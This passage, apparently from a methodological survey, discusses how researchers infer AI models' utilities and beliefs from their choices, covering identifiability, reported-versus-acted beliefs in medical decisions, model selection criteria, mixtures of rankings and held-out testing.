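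Reward functions that predict the same choices in one environment can predict different choices in another. In the treatment example, if the agent could also discharge the patient for a reward of 4.5, it would still treat, because treatment has an expected reward of 5 under both functions. If a better drug then raises the cure rate to 90%, the expected reward of treatment rises to 9 under the function that rewards a cure more, but falls to 4.2 under the one that rewards a failure more. The second function now predicts that the agent will discharge the patient, while the first still predicts treatment.

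Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the data leave researchers free to move reward between an action's possible outcomes. If the probabilities of those outcomes then change, reward functions that fit the data can give the action any expected reward. The proof requires rewards to depend on an action's outcome, not only on the situation and the action. This condition holds when researchers fit utilities to outcomes.

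New information can have the same effect as a new environment. Suppose one researcher explains the decision to treat by a belief of 0.3 and a cost ratio of 3, and another by a belief of 0.6 and a cost ratio of 1. If a blood test then puts the probability at 0.4, an AI model with a cost ratio of 3 should still treat, because its threshold is 0.25, while one with a cost ratio of 1 should stop, because its threshold is 0.5.

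*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's summary of interpretationism, the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The paper takes no side on whether this view is correct, but examines how well beliefs account for the actions of AI models in screening for kidney disease, in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) and in forecasting the results of social science experiments. Even an interpretationist needs to observe choices in varied situations, because both explanations of the treatment decision predict well until the blood test arrives.

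Varied situations can also restore identification. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if agents' choices are random in a known way, observing the same reward function under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts econometricians, who mostly have to work with the data that markets produce, with reinforcement learning researchers, who can generate whatever variation they want in a simulator. Researchers who study AI models can also create this variation, for example by changing the stated chances of a cure in a prompt while keeping the patient and the possible results the same.

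### Why simplicity does not pick out the utility function

More environments help only if researchers know the choice rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy.

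A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and point to three simple pairs that fit any policy:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner is a fixed rule that lists what to do.
- Whatever the agent does has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the planner maximises reward.
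- Whatever the agent does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the planner minimises reward.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of these three pairs takes only the policy and a few extra lines of code to specify, so each is close to the minimum complexity.

Preferring simpler programs does not determine the sign of the reward either. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. An AI model that competently tries to cure patients therefore behaves the same as one that tries to harm them and always fails.

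These results assume a reasonable programming language, one that can express operations such as negation briefly. The sensible pair could have the shortest program in a language designed to favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the three above. They argue that a sensible account of a person must specify how large each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about which choices are biased at all. This argument concerns humans, and it is less clear how much extra information a sensible account of an AI model would need.

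Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake and which rewards are plausible. Researchers who fit utilities to AI models already make such assumptions. When an AI model tends to pick whichever option comes first, they attribute this to a separate order term rather than to the utilities. That is sensible, but a utility for picking the first option would fit the choices equally well.

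### Asking the AI model what it believes

Researchers can also ask an AI model for its beliefs, but the probability it reports may have little to do with its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) proposes two tests that do not require knowing the utility function.

One test is whether the report contains everything the AI model knows about the disease that affects its decision. Suppose the model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients and treats half of them. If 20 of the treated patients have the disease but only 10 of the untreated patients do, the model's decisions contain information that its reports left out. The other test is whether the model's actions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

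The tests do require the utility function to depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. Without this restriction, a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the AI model takes for each patient would explain any behaviour, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's simple pairs.

Across four medical settings, the decisions contained some information that the reports left out. The strongest AI models' decisions contained little of it, which is good evidence that those models' reports are related to their decisions. But a model would pass both tests equally well if it consistently acted on 60% when it reported 30%, as long as a higher report always went with a higher working belief. The tests therefore cannot rule out the kind of distortion that changes the cost ratio from 2.33 to 0.67.

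*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) instead makes an assumption about utility, that more profit is better. It compares AI models' decisions about contracts with the models' own estimates of their chances of success. The decisions were approximately rational given those estimates, and the recovered utility functions all increased with wealth. The shape of such a function still depends on whether the model acts on the estimates it reports. Suppose a model stands to win or lose the same amount on a contract, and accepts only when it reports a chance of success above 60%. The loss matters 1.5 times as much as the gain if the model acts on the number it reports, but the two matter equally if it acts on 50% when it reports 60%.

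### Implied costs in medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses reported beliefs to estimate how AI models weigh diagnostic errors. The paper tests GPT-5 (at high and minimal thinking settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

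For each patient, one prompt asked for the probability of the condition. A separate prompt asked whether the AI model could decide if the condition was likely, and what it would say if it had to decide. The AI model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The expected costs are:

- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × c(false positive)
- ruling it out: p × c(false negative)
- deferring: c(deferral)

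The researchers then fitted a logit model, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). With p = 0.3 and costs of 10 for a false positive, 20 for a false negative and 4 for deferral, the expected cost is 7 for diagnosing the condition, 6 for ruling it out and 4 for deferring. The AI model would then diagnose the condition 4% of the time, rule it out 11% of the time and defer 84% of the time. Because the scale of the costs depends on the assumed noise, the researchers interpret only ratios of costs.

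They also asked each AI model what the costs should be. The table gives the share of actual decisions that match the action with the lowest expected cost:

| AI model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the AI model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with the reference probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
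| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

All the AI models stated a higher cost for false negatives, relative to false positives, than the fit implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that AI models often cannot describe the cost function behind their decisions, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the gap. The cost question asked what the costs should be when designing a clinical support system, not which costs the AI model was using. The decision prompt asked whether the condition was likely. An AI model that took this literally would say yes whenever the probability was above 50%, and the fit would then give the two errors equal costs even if the model considered a missed case far worse.

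The comparison also favours the fitted costs because they were chosen to match these decisions. Matching is easy when the decisions hardly vary. Yamin and colleagues report that the AI models almost always deferred in some settings, and a low enough cost of deferral predicts this whatever the other costs are. If an AI model always deferred, we could not tell from its decisions whether it considered a false negative worse than a false positive.

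When the researchers added random noise that moved the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports per patient changed them by less than 2%. These checks cover only random errors, which largely cancel across patients, and a consistent distortion would not cancel. In the simple treatment example, if an AI model acts on twice the odds it reports, the estimated cost ratio is twice the true one.

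### Supplying the probability

The researchers repeated the decisions with a probability included in the prompt. In one version, this was the AI model's own estimate from the separate belief prompt. If the model had already based its decisions on that estimate, including it should have changed nothing. Instead, the AI models became more decisive, and the implied disutility of deferral rose relative to that of a false positive. Including the reference probability, which the researchers calculated from patient data or from clinicians' models, had a similar effect.

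Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a change in the AI models' preferences. The models may instead have acted on different beliefs when the prompt contained no number, or followed a rule to defer whenever a number was missing. The fit cannot distinguish these explanations because it takes the beliefs and the choice rule as given. Any change in behaviour that the assumed beliefs and rule do not explain appears as a change in costs.

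The study also tested steering by telling the AI model which costs to use and then refitting its costs. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the target, though some fell short and others overshot. They moved the wrong way most often for DeepSeek R1, and did so for GPT-5 in 12.5% of settings with high thinking and 25% with minimal thinking.

If utilities and beliefs are separate parts of a decision, researchers should be able to change one, keep the other, and predict the result. Yamin and colleagues tried this by predicting how much each prompt would reduce the losses from wrong or deferred diagnoses:

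| What the prompt supplied | Correlation of actual with predicted improvement, keeping the other part fixed | Correlation when using costs fitted to the new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Reference probabilities | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The correlations in the last column are high partly because those predictions use costs fitted to the decisions they are meant to explain, so the middle column is the real test. There, predictions that kept the beliefs fixed were moderately good at capturing the effect of new costs, but those that kept the costs fixed failed to capture the effect of better probabilities. The costs fitted to the original decisions are therefore a poor guide to how these AI models would act with better information.

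Researchers can avoid part of the problem by stating the probability in every prompt and varying it, although the cost ratio they estimate may apply only to prompts that state a probability. If they must rely on reported beliefs, they can give a range of estimates. In the simple treatment example, if the odds an AI model acts on could be anywhere from half to twice the odds it reports, an estimated cost ratio of 2.33 becomes a range from 1.17 to 4.67.

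## Choosing how flexible the utility model should be

Once researchers have settled on the beliefs and the choice rule, they have to decide how many parameters the utility model may have. A utility model with too few parameters cannot represent some of the AI model's real preferences, while one with too many overfits. The best number depends on the amount of data, so researchers may need a rigid utility model for a small study and a flexible one for a large study of the same AI model.

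### From a few weights to a free probability for every pair

For 50 outcomes, which form 1,225 pairs, the main options are:

| Utility model | What the data determine | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities calculated from features | one weight per feature | a handful |
| Bradley–Terry | one score per outcome | 49 |
| Bradley–Terry with random answers | also how often the AI model answers at random | 50 |
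| Thurstonian with separate variances | a mean and a variance per outcome | 98 |
| Mixture of five Bradley–Terry models | five lists of scores and their weights | 249 |
| Free probabilities | one percentage per pair | 1,225 |

The portfolio study in an earlier section used the most rigid kind of utility model, in which utility depended only on expected return and risk. Such a utility model needs no more parameters for 5,000 portfolios than for 50, and it can predict choices between portfolios that the AI model has never compared. However, it can't capture preferences that depend on anything other than the features it includes.

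Mazeika and colleagues took their features from the AI model's activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates as it processes a text. They trained a linear probe to predict the Thurstonian mean and variance of each outcome from these activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. In larger AI models, its test accuracy approached that of utilities fitted outcome by outcome. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these AI models represent utilities internally.

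A probe like this is flexible because large language models have thousands of activations in each layer. Without restrictions, it could usually reproduce any list of 500 means, so its success is informative only if the test pairs contain outcomes that were absent from the training pairs. The reported figure is also the highest test accuracy across layers, which favours layers that happened to do well on the test pairs. Even if a probe passes a stricter test, this shows only that the activations contain the information. The AI model may not use it when it chooses.

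Allowing for random answers costs a single parameter. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young add it because AI models often refuse to choose in difficult cases, or state that they are picking at random. If α is the share of random answers, then

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y))))

Suppose an AI model picks a horse over a kayak 90% of the time, and the kayak over a mug 90% of the time. The plain Bradley–Terry model predicts that it will pick the horse over the mug 98.8% of the time, but setting α = 0.1 lowers the prediction to 94.7%. The extra parameter suits an AI model that occasionally slips even on easy pairs. The utility model still has only one ranking, and a larger utility gap still means a higher predicted percentage for the preferred option.

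At the other extreme, researchers can use the observed percentage for each pair as the prediction. This fits any preferences, but it gives no predictions for pairs that the AI model has not yet compared.

### Squared bias and variance

Suppose the AI model's true probability of picking the horse over the kayak is 70%, and researchers repeat their study many times with new answers. Suppose also that the fitted utility model predicts 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the repeats. The bias is the 5-point gap between the average prediction and the true probability. The expected squared error of a prediction is the squared bias plus the variance, here 0.05² + 0.03² = 0.0034.

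Extra parameters usually reduce the bias and increase the variance. If researchers fit k free parameters to M pairs with n answers each, and the true probabilities are near p, the average variance of the predictions is roughly

(k / M) × p(1 − p) / n

Take the 1,225 pairs and let every true probability be near 70%, so that p(1 − p) is 0.21. Assume that a single Bradley–Terry ranking misses each probability by 5 points even with unlimited data, and that a mixture of five rankings has no bias. The mean squared errors are then:

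| Utility model | 10 answers per pair | 80 answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking (49 parameters) | 0.0033 | 0.0026 |
| Mixture of five rankings (249 parameters) | 0.0043 | 0.0005 |
| Free probabilities (1,225 parameters) | 0.0210 | 0.0026 |

With 10 answers per pair, the single ranking predicts better than the mixture, even though it is wrong. The mixture becomes more accurate at about 14 answers per pair, and by 80 its error is a fifth of the single ranking's. Free probabilities need about 80 answers per pair to match the single ranking.

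The variance formula is exact for a linear utility model with equally noisy answers on every pair. For the other models, it is an approximation that works best with many answers per parameter. It also counts every parameter in full. Some of a mixture's parameters may barely affect its predictions, and a prior reduces the variance further, so a real mixture could overtake before 14 answers. But it would probably also have some bias, which would make it overtake later.

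The same formula gives a rough estimate of the error added by the separate variances in *Utility Engineering*. With 8,965 pairs and twenty answers each, the 499 extra parameters add about 0.0006 to the mean squared error for pairs near 70%. They are worth including if they correct errors of more than about 2.4 percentage points on a typical pair. Researchers can check this by fitting the utility model with and without separate variances and comparing the squared errors, rather than the accuracy, on held-out pairs.

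### Cross-validation, AIC, BIC and priors

Researchers cannot calculate the bias directly because they do not know the true probabilities, so they use cross-validation to estimate the total error. In the five-fold version, they divide the pairs into five groups, fit the utility model to four of them, predict the fifth, and repeat for each group. Each fit uses only 80% of the pairs, so the method slightly favours simpler utility models. In the example, it would switch to the mixture at about 17 answers per pair instead of 14. This method cannot assess free probabilities, because they give no prediction for a pair without answers. To include them, researchers have to hold out individual answers rather than whole pairs.

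Two formulas avoid refitting by charging a price for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log m − 2 log L

where L is the probability that the best-fitting utility model gives to the recorded answers, and m is the number of observations. Researchers choose the utility model with the lowest value.

The mixture in the example has 200 more parameters than the single ranking. AIC prefers it if log L rises by more than 200. At 80 answers per pair there are 98,000 answers, and BIC demands a rise of about 1,150. The expected rise is about 680, so AIC chooses the mixture and BIC keeps the single ranking. On average, the switch comes at these points:

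| Method | Answers per pair at which it switches to the mixture |
|---|---|
| Lowest true error | 14 |
| AIC | 14 |
| Five-fold cross-validation over pairs | 17 |
| BIC, with each pair as one observation | 84 |
| BIC, with each answer as one observation | 153 |

BIC is designed to find the true utility model given enough data, if that model is among the candidates. It is a reasonable choice for researchers who would rather miss a real second ranking than report a false one. AIC or cross-validation is better for predicting choices. AIC and BIC both assume that the parameters are identifiable, but a mixture's parameters are not identifiable when two of its rankings coincide or one has a weight of zero. Cross-validation does not depend on counting parameters, so it is the safest of the three for mixtures.

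As described earlier, priors keep the estimated utility gaps finite when answers are unanimous. They also limit flexibility, for example by making additional rankings improbable. Researchers can then compare utility models by marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the data over the prior instead of using only the best-fitting parameters.

Suppose the AI model picks the horse over the kayak in 12 answers out of 20. A rigid utility model that always predicts 50% gives this result a probability of 12%. A flexible one that assigns equal probability to every percentage from 0 to 100 gives it 4.8%, because it spreads its probability evenly over all 21 possible results. The result favours the rigid utility model by 2.5 to 1, although the flexible one could fit the data better by predicting 60%. If the AI model had picked the horse 16 times, the result would have favoured the flexible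 one by 10 to 1.

The comparison depends on the prior. If the flexible utility model considers only percentages from 50 to 100, the rigid model's lead at 12 answers shrinks to 1.6 to 1. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that the best-fitting part of the prior dominates the marginal likelihood. If half of a prior's weight is on scores that predict well and half on scores that predict terribly, the terrible half at most halves the marginal likelihood. Einsiedler proposes averaging the prediction error over the prior instead, so that the terrible half counts in full.

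### Completeness

The best utility model on the list may still miss most of the pattern in an AI model's choices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, measure how much a theory captures with

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

They estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the average response to each question. For AI models' choices, the equivalent would be to fit a separate, unconstrained choice probability to each question.

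One of their datasets contains 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. The naive prediction is the lottery's average payout. Cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters here, allows for people distorting probabilities and treating gains and losses differently.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
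| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Nearly all of the 67.38 error comes from differences among the students' answers to the same lottery. No theory that predicts from the lottery alone could remove that part of the error, so none could get close to zero.

Completeness also depends on which questions researchers ask. When Fudenberg and colleagues predicted people's first moves in simple games, one theory was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on games where one move was clearly better. A list of outcomes with many obvious comparisons would similarly make a utility model look better than it is.

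In the example with 50 outcomes, predicting 50% for every pair gives a squared error of 0.04. The single ranking, which misses by 5 percentage points, has an error of 0.0025 with unlimited data, so it is 94% complete. Estimating this figure takes a lot of data. With 10 answers per pair, the free probabilities are so noisy that the single ranking would appear to be 193% complete. It would appear to be 100% complete with 80 answers per pair, and the estimate would settle near 94% only with about a thousand. Researchers who can read an AI model's token probabilities avoid this problem.

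A high score may also come from flexibility. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative prospect theory might do well simply because it can match the lookup table on many datasets. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits invented data.

Einsiedler separates what a theory predicts in advance from what it gains by fitting. For lottery valuations from the same experiment, Einsiedler drew parameter values from a prior based on earlier studies instead of fitting them. Expected utility kept 85% of the completeness it had when fitted, and cumulative prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike results that fall short of their expectations, kept only 3%. Researchers could do the same with AI models by taking a prior from one group of models and testing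 it on another.

### How much data flexible models of human choice needed

Research on how people choose between gambles illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition to predict how often people would pick one gamble over another. Entrants had data on 90 pairs of gambles, each described by 11 numbers. Theories from psychology and economics tended to beat standard machine learning, and the winner was a collection of heuristics that psychologists had already identified. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning methods beat the psychological theories.

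In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin and colleagues (2019) attributed machine learning's weak results in predicting human choices to a lack of data. They collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems. They also trained neural networks on choices simulated from psychological theories before fitting them to small sets of real choices, which improved predictions considerably. This pretraining works like a prior because the network starts near a plausible theory and moves away only as far as needed to fit the data.

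In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) used data on this scale to compare networks with different constraints. In one network, the probability of picking a gamble depended on its expected utility, but the utility function could take any smooth shape. Another could also distort the probabilities of the outcomes. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, lifting the constraints step by step eventually allowed intransitive choices and interactions between the two gambles.

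The unconstrained network outperformed every existing psychological theory when trained on all the data, but the constrained networks did better when trained on small portions of it. A mixture of classic theories eventually matched the unconstrained network and needed far less data to perform well. The mixture's structure evidently left out little that mattered, and it meant the model did not have to learn everything from scratch.

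Researchers can also use a flexible model to improve a simple one. Ho and Griffiths describe how Agrawal and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine, a dataset of more than ten million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should hit. Agrawal's team looked for choices that a neural network predicted better than an interpretable model did, then added the missing features to the interpretable model until the two performed about equally well. Someone studying an AI model could use a flexible utility model to improve a single ranking in the same way.

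Data are easier to collect from AI models than from people. Chawla and colleagues report that collecting the answers for their final analysis, across 28 combinations of AI model and task, took about 251 hours of GPU time. Studies of AI models can therefore often use more flexible utility models than studies of people.

### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues used a mixture to explain why AI models' choices are sometimes intransitive. They argue that training on text by millions of authors, and on feedback from many annotators, could leave an AI model with several consistent rankings, any of which may determine a given answer.

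Seven AI models with open weights were tested on four tasks of 50 items each. They had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in every task, in both orders and under four prompts. The prompts differed in their wording and in whether they asked the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian. Randomly chosen letters labelled the options.

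The researchers first tested whether the AI model's answers satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. For each item, they calculated the average share of comparisons it won. They then fitted a curve in which an item's chance of beating another rises with the difference between their averages, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve. In nearly all cases, the model's real answers violated the condition by more than the simulated ones did. The result held when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately, so pooling across prompts and orders does not explain it.

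The violations varied greatly in size. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the typical average shortfall was 9.2 percentage points more than chance would produce. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points, which was statistically significant but far too small to matter for most purposes.

The curve is an approximation, because even if an AI model follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the difference in average wins that corresponds to a given probability can vary along the list. With 50 scores evenly spaced from −5 to 5, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a difference in average wins of about 0.10 in the middle of the list and 0.06 at the top. This could distort the test when violations are tiny, but it is unlikely to produce a shortfall of several points.

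### What the transitivity test leaves standing

The test rejects utility models in which every item has the same kind of random variation. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they count the Thurstonian fit by Mazeika and colleagues among the approaches they test. But that fit gives each item its own variance, so it can violate this condition, as in the earlier example with a vaguely described mug.

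Cycles of majorities would be better evidence against a model with separate variances. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But 50 items form 19,600 triads, and one cycle among them is little evidence of how common cycles are. The appendix mentions a measure of violations of the weak condition, but its results table gives only violations of the strong condition and one other measure, so it is unclear how much of the intransitivity separate variances could explain.

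### How many rankings the mixture finds

In the second step, Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture with up to five lists of Bradley–Terry scores and a prior that favours a small number of lists. To count the rankings, they calculated an effective number from the weights w:

effective number = exp(−Σ w log w)

Five equal weights give 5, and a single ranking with all the weight gives 1. Human answers to the moral dilemmas had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give about 2.6. The largest human component protects children and pregnant women, while the next protects law-abiding people of high status. The results for the AI models were:

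| AI model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

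The asterisks mark four fits that did not converge. The fitting software explores possible parameter values in several separate runs, and for these fits the runs disagreed or showed other signs of trouble, so the numbers with asterisks are weak evidence.

Chawla and colleagues report that, in tests on artificial answers, recovery was good for up to four rankings and worse for five. However, the appendix lists tests with only one, two, three and five rankings, so the claim about four seems to be an interpolation. Recovery also failed when random answers dominated or when there were many similar rankings. Four of the numbers in the table are above 4, where the evidence for recovery is weakest, and two of them are close to the maximum of 5 that the researchers imposed.

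The artificial answers all came from the mixture itself, so the check doesn't show what the procedure would find if an AI model had one ranking and unequal variances. Researchers could test this by generating answers from one ranking with unequal variances, fitting the mixture to them, and counting the rankings in the fitted mixture.

### Whether the mixture predicts better

A utility model with about 250 parameters could easily overfit, and Chawla and colleagues tested for this with five-fold cross-validation. They held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared the mixture with a plain Bradley–Terry model and one that allows random answers. The mixture matched or beat both in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. Because these gains are on held-out pairs, the mixture must capture something real that a single ranking with equal noise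 misses.

The gains do not line up well with the number of rankings. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on jokes and city populations to the fits having close to one ranking, but their table shows more than one ranking for five of the seven AI models on jokes and for four on city populations, which is also the number on half-lives. A fit can evidently have several rankings without predicting much better, so the count alone is weak evidence that an AI model has several sets of preferences.

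The factual tasks are further evidence of this. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas. The mixture alone cannot be used to tell the two apart. OLMo 3 7B has an effective 4.86 rankings for city populations and 2.43 for moral dilemmas, but the higher number for populations is not plausibly a sign of plural values.

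Different prompts could also produce separate rankings. The transitivity test treated each prompt and order separately, but the mixture used the pooled answers. If an AI model followed one ranking when playing a role and another when not, the mixture would give both rankings equal weight, even though the prompt determined which one applied. Adding the prompt and order to the utility model would show how many rankings remain after accounting for them.

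### Correlated noise and the missing comparisons

Chawla and colleagues concede that their data do not separate a mixture from correlated noise. The percentages from the example with the vague mug show why. The horse beats the kayak almost every time, the kayak beats the mug 58% of the time, and the horse beats the mug 66% of the time. At least three accounts fit:

- The mug's utility varies a lot, while those of the horse and the kayak are steady.
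- The mug's utility is steady, while those of the horse and the kayak rise and fall together.
- The AI model follows one of three rankings: horse, kayak, mug (58%); horse, mug, kayak (8%); or mug, horse, kayak (34%).

The number of rankings in the third account depends on the number of outcomes as well as on the AI model. If the scores for the horse and the kayak rise and fall together by continuously varying amounts, a mixture with five lists of scores can only approximate this, and the five lists would not correspond to five distinct sets of values.

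More outcomes can help separate these accounts. If only the mug is vague, its comparisons with everything else should be erratic, while comparisons among the other outcomes stay consistent. Researchers could therefore include a Thurstonian model with separate variances in the same cross-validation. For 50 outcomes it has 98 free parameters, about the same as a mixture of two rankings. Chawla and colleagues compared only the two ends of this range, with about 50 and about 250 parameters. Their results show that more flexibility helps on some tasks, but not whether it should come from variances, correlations or additional rankings.

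A difference in standards explains why the result also appears to conflict with that of Wasson and colleagues, who found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted any mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to fit the token probabilities exactly. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues consider are all mixtures of rankings, so none could fit the other 47 sets exactly. But Chawla and colleagues asked only whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking, which it can do even if all its predictions are slightly off.

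The two studies also used different data. They have no AI models in common, and Chawla and colleagues pooled eight combinations of prompt and order, which can make a mixture fit when it didn't before pooling. Applying the test by Wasson and colleagues to each combination separately, with an allowance for sampling error, would show whether the mixtures still fit without pooling.

Evidence other than the choices themselves could also help. Chawla and colleagues suggest examining AI models' activations, or the reasoning that some models write before they answer. If one ranking fitted the answers that follow reasoning about age, and another fitted those that follow reasoning about obeying the law, there would be more reason to treat the two rankings as separate sets of preferences.

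## Testing the fitted utility function on new choices and other behaviour

Researchers fit utilities to a few thousand answers, but they usually want to draw conclusions about other pairs, other outcomes, other prompts, or what the AI model does when nobody asks about its preferences. Each of these conclusions needs its own test, in which researchers set aside data of that kind before fitting. The tests in this table become more demanding from top to bottom:

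| What researchers hold out | What success shows | How information can leak from the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers to each pair | The AI model's answers are stable | At temperature 0, new answers are copies of old ones |
| Whole pairs | The scores predict new combinations of known outcomes | The fit uses a pair in one order and the test uses it in the other |
| Whole outcomes | The utility model's features capture what matters to the AI model | Near-copies of an outcome stay in the fitting data |
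| A prompt wording | The choices do not depend on one wording | Researchers pick the test wording after seeing the results |
| An answer format | The utilities are more than a product of one-letter answers | The same obvious favourite wins in both formats |
| A kind of behaviour | The utilities help to predict what the AI model does outside the questionnaire | The prompt hints at how the AI model should behave |

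### New answers and new pairs

An AI model that picked a kayak over a mug in 14 answers out of 20 will probably pick it about 14 times in the next 20. A list of the percentages for each pair predicts this as well as any utility function does, so predicting new answers to old pairs is not evidence for a utility function. Accuracy on single answers also has a ceiling. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the favoured outcome in each pair 90.3% of the time on average. Even someone who knew every percentage exactly could predict only about 90% of single answers, unless they also knew the order of the options. Predicting the majority answer for each pair avoids this ceiling.

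Holding out whole pairs tests whether scores fitted to some pairs predict choices in others. In their original paper, Mazeika and colleagues reported "test accuracy" for the fitted utilities without describing the test data. According to the NeurIPS version, the test data were random held-out pairs. Each of the 500 outcomes appeared in about 36 of the 8,965 fitted pairs, so the 92.0% accuracy for GPT-4o is evidence about new combinations of outcomes already used in the fitting.

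Zhou and Ackerman used the same kind of test for each of their 28 fits, which covered seven AI models and four lists of outcomes. Before an adaptive procedure chose which pairs to ask about, they set aside 5% of all pairs, between 459 and 701 per list, so the procedure could never select a test pair. Accuracy on the test pairs ranged from 88.9% to 100%.

In some designs, no such test can cover certain pairs. Wang and colleagues had AI models choose which of two questions to answer, from ten categories of 20 questions each. They compared the first question in each category with the first question in every other category, the second with the second, and so on. This gave 900 pairs, split into 20 separate groups of ten questions. The design works for comparing categories, because every group contains one question from each. But no pair links one group to another, so the scores of questions in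 different groups can't be compared, and holding out some of the 900 pairs would not reveal this.

### When accuracy on the fitting data is nearly harmless

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Daniel Autenrieth asked GPT-5.1 to compare every possible pair of outcomes, which left no new pairs for a test. The outcomes were 144 descriptions of how an AI system might behave in teaching. They came from 48 principles that a panel of experts had developed and rated, such as letting learners discover a pattern for themselves. For each principle, one description followed it, one was neutral and one contradicted it. GPT-5.1 judged all 10,296 pairs ten times each, five in each order, and the fitted Thurstonian utilities matched its preference in 92.79% of pairs.

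The method compares the predictions with the same answers that went into the fit, so overfitting could have raised this figure. To see by how much, suppose an AI model answered by flipping coins. If a utility model has one score for each of N outcomes and the M pairs are spread evenly, its accuracy on the coin flips used for fitting is roughly

1/2 + arcsin(√((N − 1)/M)) / π

where (N − 1)/M is the weight that a pair's own answers have in its own prediction. For 144 outcomes the results are:

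| Pairs asked | Accuracy on the fitting data | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 143, forming a tree | 100% | 50% |
| 286 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,430 | 60% | 50% |
| All 10,296 | 54% | no new pairs left |

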